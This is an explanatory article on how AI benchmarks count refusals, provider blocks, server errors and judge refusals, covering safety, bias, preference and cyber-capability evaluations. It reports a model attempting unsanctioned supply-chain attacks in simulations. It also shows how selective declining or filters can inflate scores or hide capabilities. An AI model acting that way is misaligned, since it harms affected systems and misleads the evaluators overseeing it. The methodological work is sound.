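A provider block makes the service safer, but a server error does not, because the same request may get an answer a minute later. The documentation for Azure's *refusal scorer*, part of a Microsoft testing tool, shows a filtered reply automatically scored as a refusal. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) counts blocks as safe but gives rates with and without them for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made harmful disclosures in 21.5% of all 480 requests and 26.6% of the 387 that were not blocked.

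*Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, recorded blocked and empty outputs from closed models as "harmful" and called this conservative. Whether it is conservative depends on the item, because if the model's task is to label a joke, a block counts as a correct answer whenever the joke really is harmful. Blocks affected well under 1% of the samples, so the rule had little effect on the results.

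An empty or garbled reply to a harmful request is harmless but no evidence that the model would refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models, and classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as deflections or failed output. A model that writes poor Hindi can therefore look safe in Hindi, and might become less safe as its Hindi improves. Among larger and closed models, genuine refusals were the largest category in every language.

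Some benchmarks keep these cases apart. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, has a third label, "unclear", for replies that are empty or impossible to score. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as programming agents and separated agents that stopped for safety reasons from agents that could not do the task.

Even genuine refusals can make a safety score hard to interpret, because they provide little evidence of what the model writes when it does answer. According to *UniSAFE* (2026), GPT-5 had a higher rate of non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals or blocks. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that high refusal rates contributed to the low harm scores of Claude models, and that newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors.

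### When the grading model refuses

Safety tests often use a second model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and that model may refuse to grade the worst replies. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tried several judges on replies by DBRX-Instruct, one of the least safe models in their test. GPT-4o graded every reply, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%. It refused mostly where the tested model was weaker and gave more harmful replies.

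Suppose a model gives 100 replies, 40 of them harmful, and the judge refuses to grade 27 of the harmful ones. Dropping the ungraded replies leaves 13 harmful out of 73, so the measured rate of harm falls from 40% to 18%. A safer model loses fewer grades this way, so its rate falls less and the gap between the two models shrinks.

*SomaliBench Eval* had the same problem with 34 of 800 replies, which it labelled by hand. It also reran four requests that had failed in transit.

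### No harmful answers in 108 trials

Missing answers also matter when an evaluator finds no unsafe behaviour. If none of n independent trials is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which rises as n falls. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) gives this bound as 2.7% for 108 trials and 4.1% for 72.

If 36 of 108 requests fail, the other 72 produce no unsafe responses, and the evaluator counts the failures as safe, the published upper bound on the unsafe response rate is 2.7%. Using only the 72 completed trials raises the bound to 4.1%. That figure still assumes that the failures were unrelated to the model's behaviour. Without that assumption, up to 36 of the 108 trials (33%) could have been unsafe.

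The study excluded from the denominator two requests that failed before the model produced any output. It kept malformed tool calls and unfinished runs in the denominator because the model had produced them.

### Refusals filtered out of a bias test

A bias test compares what a model writes about different groups of people. Evaluators often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that" gives them little to measure. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what this step removes.

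The study used two sets of 60 prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or childcare. The first set asked models how they would feel about the situation, and the second asked what someone should do, for example about housing assistance. Three small open-weight models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each answered two versions of every prompt, which gave 360 replies per set.

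All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama, and they were unevenly distributed:

| Llama 3.1 | Prompts about feelings | Prompts about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, North Korean | 43 of 60 (72%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Refused, American | 20 of 60 (33%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

Discarding the refusals removes this difference from the data. The remaining replies can still show other kinds of bias. For example, on the prompts about feelings, the Llama judge flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans.

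The researchers then put the refusals back and scored them with two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four model judges. None of the seven tools identified the unequal refusals, and several made the test look fairer. The Llama judge's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03, the Mistral judge's from 4.96 to 3.78, and the Bias-Lexicon word list's from 2.16 to 1.95.

The ratios fell because these tools score nearly every refusal as unbiased. The filter kept 76% of the North Korean replies and 89% of the American ones, so counting the refusals as unbiased lowers the North Korean rate more. That alone would cut the ratio by about 14%, making the group that the model refused more often look better treated.

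The ratio for the other word list, HurtLex, did rise, but by accident, because the list contains the word "can", which the software found in "I can't". The judges assess one reply at a time, so even a better judge could not detect which group gets more refusals. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score of the completed answers.

Errors in detecting refusals can also distort results. Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the first search pattern missed. With that pattern, the ratio on the prompts about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

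The study shows that a refusal filter can hide unequal treatment, but not how common this is. It tested only three small models, and only one refused. Llama may also have reacted to international sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which also found uneven refusals by Llama 3.1, describes another confounder. Appearing more often in toxic prompts inflates a group's refusal rate. Kashif and colleagues avoided this by using the same situations for both nationalities.

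### Missing answers in a study of AI preferences

Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI systems ask models what they would prefer, for instance about being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. These questions have no answer key, so the evaluator cannot score a missing answer as wrong or as safe. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 such outcomes in five question formats, with five repeats. Including some open-ended interviews, the study made 11,528 calls, the same number to each model.

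| Model | Valid answers | Main reasons for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% to 100% | Various |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | Malformed answers (8.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | Refusals (18.4%), malformed answers (14.7%) |
| Hermes 3.1 | 37.1% | Malformed answers (54.3%), often cut off by the token cap |

The share of valid answers also depended on the question's format, so a refusal rate from one format is a poor guide to the rate in another. Models gave valid answers 92.3% of the time when the question described different intensities in words, but 71.9% of the time when it asked how much of one outcome they would trade for another. All eight models had passed a 50-question screening test designed to exclude those that refused too often.

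Some valid answers were also uninformative. In the trading format, Claude answered exactly zero on every item that could be scored. These answers count as successes in the answer rate, but they don't show which outcomes Claude prefers.

Hung's main analysis needed a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repeat. Only 158 of the 3,000 scores (5.3%) were missing, but they were concentrated in Claude, Hermes and Llama, and excluding those three models removed 37.5% of the data. Among the remaining five models, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the question format.

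That figure held up when Hung left out single models or formats, but it describes five models that answer almost everything, so we don't know whether it also applies to models that often decline. The missing answers also made a comparison between Hermes and Llama, which share base weights, unreliable. Their preferences hardly correlated (0.05), but Hermes gave so few usable answers that this could be mostly noise.

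### Dangerous capabilities behind a filter

Evaluators also test whether models could help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Counting blocked tasks as failures lowers the score on these tests and makes the model look less dangerous. A score measured with a filter on describes what the public service will do, but it is only a lower bound on what the underlying model can do.

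Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models three times on each of 39 offensive security challenges from the Cybench benchmark. They counted refusals as failures, and their refusal count includes both provider blocks and refusals by the model itself. The fourth column below is derived from their published figures. The last column shows later runs, made after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

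| Model | Refused | Success over all 117 runs | Success over runs not refused | Success in later runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 (87%) | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 (99%) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 (100%) | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | None | Not run |

Sol is larger than Luna and Terra, the other two GPT-5.6 models, but it came last of the three in the first runs and first in the later ones. Its first score was 9.4%, with refusals counted as failures, so its success rate without refusals could have been anywhere from 9.4% to 100%. Excluding the refusals would have given 100%, which is closer to the later score of 87.2% but too high.

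The verification may not explain the whole change. Luna's score fell in the later runs, and the provider's systems may have changed between the two sets of runs. Kassianik and colleagues therefore don't treat them as a controlled experiment. They describe Fable's 0% as a "policy-filter outcome", not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

They counted refusals differently on BOTS v1, a test in which models investigate past attacks using security logs. They noted a refusal anywhere in a run but kept any points the run earned. Fable had refusals in 5 of 93 runs and still earned 88.4% of the points. The 5 is not directly comparable to the 117 on Cybench, because the Cybench count includes only failed runs. But Fable's BOTS v1 result shows that its Cybench score is a poor measure of its general knowledge of security.

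API errors can also hide dangerous capability. Six of MiniMax M3's 117 Cybench runs ended in such errors, which the researchers counted as failures. If all six had succeeded, the model's score of 76.5% would have been about five points higher.

### Were the safeguards on or off?

A reader can't interpret a dangerous-capability score without knowing whether the provider's filters were active. Government institutes often arrange with developers to turn the filters off, and disclose that they did. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports attacks on a simulated company network with "cyber safeguards disabled", and adds that the results do not reflect public deployment.

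The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also disabled system-level safeguards on closed American models when it evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. It did so "to reduce refusals" and measure maximal capabilities, and noted that the public versions have the safeguards on. This matters for comparisons between countries. Kimi K3 scored 86.3% in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs, far ahead of Sol's first result and Fable's 0%, and a reader could have mistaken that gap for a Chinese lead in ability.

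Turning filters off also matters in tests of what a model attempts without permission. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI explains that it disabled the model's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. With the classifiers on, a blocked attempt could have looked like good behaviour.

Developers also sometimes disclose whether a model's classifiers were on during a test. OpenAI states in its account of outside cyber evaluations that UK AISI disabled the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for a test that began in July 2026.

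Other benchmarks deliberately test the whole service. The industry consortium MLCommons defines the system tested by its AILuminate safety benchmark as everything between the prompt and the reply, including any guardrails (*What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). A provider that adds a better filter should get a better grade on this benchmark, because its users are safer. In a test of the underlying model, the same filter would only hide how the model itself responds.

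*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has a checklist for benchmark makers, which includes stating whether they evaluate the model alone or with its safeguards, and recording the access date and interface. Disabling safeguards removes the provider's filters, but the model itself can still refuse, so the test may not show its full ability. Test reports therefore also need to state how many times the model still refused.

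## Which counting rule should a benchmark use, and what should it report?

The right denominator depends on what the score is meant to measure. In the 200-question example, the closed model got 136 questions right and 24 wrong, and 40 answers were missing. Suppose that 20 of those requests failed because of rate limits and server errors, and that the provider's safety filter blocked the other 20. The model's accuracy then depends on the counting rule:

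| Counting rule | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every missing answer as wrong | How often a customer with this account and these settings gets a correct answer | 136/200 = 68% |
| Drop every missing answer | How often an answer is correct when one arrives | 136/160 = 85% |
| Drop transport failures, count blocks, refusals and unreadable replies as wrong | How the model behaves through this service once a request gets through | 136/180 = 75.6% |
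| Rerun transport failures until none remain, then count what is still missing as wrong | How the model scores through this service without temporary faults | 151/200 = 75.5% |

For the last row, the evaluator resends the 20 failed requests. The filter blocks two of them, and the model gets 15 of the other 18 right. Rerunning removes the temporary faults, but the number of blocks rises from 20 to 22.

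Here, dropping the 20 transport failures gives almost the same score as rerunning them, because they occurred at random. If they had been timeouts, which mostly happen on hard questions, dropping them would probably have given a higher score than rerunning them with a longer time limit.

An evaluator can use different rules for different purposes, as Epoch AI does for its comparison of hosting companies and its own leaderboard. For comparing models' capabilities, the best default is to rerun transport failures and publish accuracy over attempted items next to accuracy over answered items. The first figure covers the same number of items for every model, and the second shows how much the remaining losses could matter. In tests of harmful behaviour, the cautious choice is to count missing answers as harmful.

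### Delivered performance depends on the route

Accuracy over attempted items measures what customers receive only if they use the model in the same way as the evaluator. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and through the chat websites. They waited until every session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds so that a model update could not explain a difference.

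Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API than on the website. The largest gap in plain accuracy was on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the website. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the order of two models also reversed. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

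The researchers could score 101,977 of 102,048 replies, so missing answers did not cause the average gap between the API and the chat app. Even an API score that counts every missing answer as wrong can therefore be a poor estimate of what people get in the chat app. A benchmark that reports "delivered performance" needs to describe the access route, the account and the settings.

### One denominator for every model

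*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest rule, counting refusals, unreadable replies, server errors, timeouts and lost results as wrong. It tested 21 models on questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions and divided every model's correct answers by the same totals, 9,905 for text questions and 2,579 for questions with images.

They also removed 93 questions before scoring because Japan's health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a usable answer. This lowered N equally for every model, whereas OpenAI omitted 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks from its own results.

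Xun and colleagues chose the fixed denominator so that a model could not raise its score by declining hard questions. That is a good reason to count refusals as wrong, but a weaker one for server errors, because a server error has nothing to do with medical knowledge and is not a case of the model declining to answer. Their scoring program saves a description of each error, so anyone with the result files could separate server errors from refusals.

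The rule also fits one of their experiments less well than the other. To find out whether models use the images, the researchers asked the image questions again without them. GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing and gave no answer. This reply was sensible but counted as wrong, while a model that guessed would sometimes be right by luck. If a model declined 5% of these questions and guesses would have been right a fifth of the time, its accuracy without images would be one percentage point lower than if it had guessed, and the images would seem one point more useful to it. Xun and colleagues ran a separate test that forced the models to guess, and they report alternative versions of the result.

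### Dropping unreadable and refused replies

Wang and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. They excluded empty, unreadable and refused replies, and compared the API with the website only on questions they could score on both. This suits their purpose, which was to isolate the effect of using the API rather than the website.

Only 71 replies, or 0.07%, were lost overall, but the losses were concentrated. The published rates imply that 27 of them came from GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ, 20 on the website and seven through the API. GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 2.5 points higher on the website than through the API. If the missing replies counted as wrong, that lead would shrink to about 1.2 points. An evaluator should therefore publish the losses for each model and benchmark, not just the overall rate.

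More generally, a model can raise its accuracy over answered items by declining any question on which its chance of being right is below its current accuracy. The closed model in the example is right on 136 of the 160 questions it answers (85%). If it declined 20 questions on which it would have got 16 right, its score would rise to 120/140 (85.7%), although users would get 16 fewer correct answers.

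A shorter time limit or a stricter filter that removes the same 20 questions raises the closed model's score just as much as deliberate refusals would.

### Dropping only the API errors

In their study of upgrades between OpenAI models, Xu and Wu use the mixed rule from the third row of the table, because an unparseable reply is as useless as a wrong one to software that depends on an API.

The treatment of API errors did not affect their scores because they retried until no errors remained. They also set no cap on reply length, and the results contain no cut-off replies and only ten refusals. Format failures were far more common, and on one benchmark they determined whether the newest model looked worse than its predecessor.

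That benchmark, IFBench, tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. It has a strict score and a loose one that overlooks superficial differences in format. The published counts show what happens to the comparison under each way of treating the format failures:

| Format failures on IFBench | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong (strict score) | 64.6% | 60.7% | −3.9 points |
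| Dropped | 68.1% | 66.8% | −1.4 |
| Counted as right (loose score) | 69.8% | 69.8% | About 0 |

A company whose software breaks on a misplaced symbol would see a real decline, but a person reading the replies would not. IFBench tests exact compliance, so the strict score is its natural headline. For a benchmark of medical knowledge, the loose score would be better. Dropping the format failures measures neither compliance nor knowledge well.

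The mixed rule also depends heavily on how the evaluator classifies each failure. In the 200-question example, a harness that recorded the 20 blocks as API errors would remove them from the denominator and raise the score from 75.6% to 85%. Evaluators should therefore classify each outcome from the stop codes and logs, using definitions they wrote before seeing the scores.

Benchmarks should count timeouts separately, because a slow server and a model that reasons for too long can both cause them. Yang and Wang report a timeout count for Gemini 4 Argon's impossible beam designs. Their main results table also has a "No answer" column, which lists 19 of 76 calls for Gemini 4 Argon, 12 for Claude Haiku 5.5, six for Gemini 3.8 Flash and none for the other nine models.

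Yang and Wang also use different denominators for different questions. They count a call without an answer as a failure to reject an impossible design. But when they examine what three models wrote after accepting such designs, they leave out six calls that returned nothing and use the other 74 replies. Both choices are reasonable, and readers can follow them because the paper gives the counts.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

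Accuracy over attempted items rewards guessing over refusing, because a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, while a guess might be right. Accuracy over answered items has the opposite problem, since a cautious model can score highly while answering very few items.

AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, avoids this by reporting both accuracy over all the questions and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

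Take two hypothetical models and 100 questions, and ignore partly correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 60, 40, 0 | 55, 5, 40 |
| Accuracy over attempted items | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy over answered items | 60% | 92% |
| Hallucination rate | 40/40 = 100% | 5/45 = 11% |
| Contribution to the index (out of 15 points) | 6.0 | 9.9 |

Model A answers slightly more questions correctly, and model B is much better at declining to answer when it would be wrong. Accuracy alone shows only the first difference. The index combines both using weights that Artificial Analysis chose, so the accuracy figure is more useful to a reader who cares only about knowledge.

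Under these weights, a correct answer to one of the 40 questions model B declined would raise its index by about 0.09 points, and a wrong answer would lower it by about 0.11. Guessing therefore raises its expected index only if its chance of being right is above about 56%. Under accuracy over attempted items, any chance above zero is enough.

Wang and colleagues score a 200-question version of AA-Omniscience differently, dropping the questions that a model did not attempt. This rule would give model B 92%. In their table, the share of replies they could score is 100% for every system on this benchmark, so they do not count declined questions as losses there. A benchmark can therefore have a high scoring rate even when its denominator leaves out many questions.

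Blocks can also distort the hallucination rate. The grading instructions that Wang and colleagues reproduce give an empty response as an example of a question the model did not attempt. Suppose a provider's filter removes 20 of model A's 40 wrong answers and the harness stores them as empty replies. A's hallucination rate falls from 100% to 50%, and its contribution to the index rises from 6.0 to 8.5 points. A would appear more honest about its limits, although only the filter had changed. Readers can't detect this from the grades alone, so the evaluator also has to report the provider blocks.

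### A sample results table

Readers can calculate every accuracy figure discussed so far from the number of questions that ended in each outcome. If an evaluator publishes those counts, readers can apply a different counting rule without running the benchmark again. The table gives the counts for the 200-question example before and after the evaluator reran the transport failures.

| | Closed model, first attempt | Closed model, after reruns | Open model |
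|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted items (N) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 136 | 151 | 160 |
| Wrong | 24 | 27 | 40 |
| Model refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider blocks | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Unreadable responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport failures | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer rate | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| Accuracy over attempted items | 68% | 75.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy over answered items | 85% | 84.8% | 80% |
| Worst-case bounds | 68% to 88% | 75.5% to 86.5% | 80% |
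| Open model on the items the closed model answered | 124 of 160 (77.5%) | 140 of 178 (78.7%) | |
| Answers from a fallback model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the reruns, the closed model leads by about six points on the questions that both models answered. Across all 200 questions, it could be from 4.5 points behind to 6.5 points ahead. Both results belong in the report, because readers can't rely on the first for the blocked subject, and the second doesn't show how the models compared on the same questions.

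The first-attempt column should stay in the report or its appendix because it shows how reliable the service was during the test, and the final column does not. The 20 failures will matter to anyone who plans to use the model without a program that keeps retrying failed queries.

Bounds add little when almost no answers are missing. Missing answers cannot reverse the order of two models if the leader's advantage on attempted items is larger than the share of answers missing for the other model. With a three-point lead, for example, the order is safe if the other model lost 1% of its answers, but the report needs the bounds if it lost 5%. Sampling error applies either way.

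When a second model answers blocked questions, the evaluator should also report the blended score, as Vals AI did for Claude Fable 5, and the number of answers the second model wrote.

### The settings behind the counts

The counts don't show how the evaluator obtained the answers. The evaluator can provide this information by publishing a short record of the run with the results. The entries here are examples.

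| What to record | Example entry | What it lets readers check |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Transport failures rerun; other missing answers count as wrong | Whether two published scores are comparable |
| Model and route | Identifier requested and identifier returned with each reply; provider's own API | Which model answered |
| Safeguards and fallback | Default filters on, fallback off | Whether the score describes the model or the service |
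| Dates | 3 to 5 November 2026, questions shuffled | Whether a filter or model changed during the test |
| Retries | Up to ten for rate limits and server errors, one for blocks | Whether some questions had extra chances |
| Time limit | 60 minutes, replies streamed, timeouts counted separately | Whether long replies are missing |
| Token cap | 64,000, including hidden reasoning | Whether the cap cut off wordy models |
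| Extractor or grader | Version of the script; grading model, its prompt and settings | Whether a program misread the answers |
| Stored outputs | Every attempt, with text, stop code and time | Whether another rule gives another result |

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that this information was often missing. They looked for nine settings in each benchmark, including the prompt, the extraction rule and the denominator. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings.

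Even a documented setting may not match the code. The CyberMetric paper describes choosing answers with some randomness, but its released script makes the model pick the most likely word each time. The cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 40 points differently under the two settings, and 274 of its 500 answers changed between right and wrong. In a CTI-Bench task, the prompt requires the answer on the last line, but the program that extracts answers takes the last one anywhere in the reply. These two rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found an answer. For this reason, Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing the extractor as runnable code, along with the denominator rule and the share of invalid replies.

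Stored outputs are the most useful item on the list because they allow later corrections. Berriche and colleagues distinguish rescoring, which applies a new extractor or denominator to the old replies, from regeneration, which queries the model again. Rescoring isolates the effect of the new rule exactly, while regeneration also changes the replies, which may come from an updated model. Xu and Wu published their whole archive, including the model identifier and time returned with each reply, so others can recalculate their statistics after OpenAI retires the models.

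An evaluator has to keep the failed attempts as well as the final replies. If the harness overwrites a blocked reply when a retry succeeds, the archive will have no record of the block.

### What existing formats and tools provide

No single format has yet settled these questions, but one already covers parts of the record. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared file format for evaluation results and a public collection that uses it. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had arrived in 31 different formats. The paper illustrates why the details matter with two *MMLU* scores for the same Llama model, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the evaluators used different harnesses. The collection keeps both as valid records.

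A record in this format lists the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and how to read the score, such as whether higher is better. An optional second file can hold the prompt, reply and score for each question. With that file, a reader can count the outcomes and find the questions that two models share.

However, the format requires very little. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records on purpose, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. A record can pass the automatic checks with one accuracy figure and no question-level file. That is sensible for an archive of old results but too lenient for a new leaderboard. Evaluators who publish new results should include the question-level file, or at least put the outcome counts in the free-form field for additional details.

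In practice, the harness sets the counting rule, sometimes without anyone choosing it. By default, UK AISI's Inspect stops an evaluation when a question still produces an error after retries. If the evaluator instead allows a certain number or share of errors, Inspect leaves the questions with errors out of the average. Its log records the total number of questions and the number completed.

Inspect treats a provider block as a reply rather than an error, and the scoring program will usually mark it wrong. An evaluator who allows errors and changes nothing else therefore ends up using the mixed rule, which gives 75.6% in the example. The rule is defensible, but readers won't know it was used unless the evaluator reports it.

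The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. Counting rules matter at each step, since an evaluator should choose the rule before the run, log the outcomes during it, and publish both afterwards.

### Lessons from surveys and clinical trials

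Survey researchers faced the same problem decades ago, when pollsters could each choose the definition of response rate that made their surveys look best. The American Association for Public Opinion Research now publishes standard definitions. Its strictest response rate is the number of completed interviews divided by the number of people in the sample who were or might have been eligible. A contact rate is the share of people the interviewers reached, and a cooperation rate is the share of those reached who took part.

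On the closed model's first attempt, 180 of 200 questions went through without a transport failure, a contact rate of 90%. The model gave a readable answer to 160 of those, a cooperation rate of 89%. Multiplying the two rates gives the 80% answer rate. A second model with a contact rate of 100% and a cooperation rate of 80% would have the same answer rate, but rerunning its failed questions would recover few answers.

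Standard definitions make survey response rates comparable, but they don't make the results accurate. A poll with a low response rate can be right if the people who answered resemble those who didn't, and a high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Likewise, requiring models to answer, say, 95% of a benchmark's questions would be a poor substitute for publishing the counts, because the missing 5% could all come from one subject.

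Reports of clinical trials usually include a flow diagram, as the CONSORT reporting guidelines recommend. It shows how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost during the trial and included in the analysis, with the reasons for the losses. For the closed model, the diagram would show 200 questions, 20 lost to transport failures, 20 lost to blocks, and 160 answers, of which 136 are right. A separate diagram for each subject would show whether the blocks had removed half of the biology questions.

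Intention-to-treat analysis in clinical trials also resembles the fixed denominator. Researchers count every patient in their assigned group, even those who stopped the treatment. This prevents a drug from looking better because the people it didn't help dropped out. But researchers still have to make an assumption about patients whose outcomes are unknown. Counting a missing benchmark answer as wrong is one such assumption, and the benchmark's report should say so.

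### Cost, private questions and undisclosed changes

Most of this reporting takes little work because the harness already has the codes and replies. Reruns take more work, but only the failed questions need them. In the example, resending 20 requests adds 10% to the number of calls. Resending each of the 20 blocked questions five times would add another 50% and might recover nothing, so the evaluator should base retries on why the request failed.

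An evaluator with a tight budget will often gain more from these reruns than from repeating the whole benchmark, unless there are too few failures to affect the ranking.

Private test sets are a harder problem because publishing the raw replies would often reveal the questions. Evaluators keep these questions secret so that companies can't train models on them. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index are private, and together they make up 60% of the score.

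The evaluator can still publish a file that lists, for each question, a random label, the subject, the outcome and whether the answer was right. Readers could then calculate every figure in the sample table, including the comparison on shared questions, without seeing the questions. Subject labels might reveal too much about a very small benchmark, so the evaluator could instead give an independent auditor access to the full records. Public benchmarks can raise similar concerns. For example, Berriche and colleagues export their scores and settings to Every Eval Ever but withhold the question-level content on ethical grounds.

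Wang and colleagues point out that commercial companies generally don't reveal which exact version of a model produced each reply on their chat websites. Even in the API, one of the names the researchers used, "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", refers to whichever version is current, while "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" refers to a dated version. Evaluators should request the dated name where there is one and save the model name the API returns.

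A dated name identifies the model but not the filter, the hidden instructions or the servers around it. A provider can change any of these without changing the name, and an outsider may notice only when the block rate or reply length changes. Evaluators can check for such changes by asking the model the same few questions at the start and end of a run. If the replies differ by more than the model's usual variation, readers can at least use the published dates to identify which version of the service was scored.
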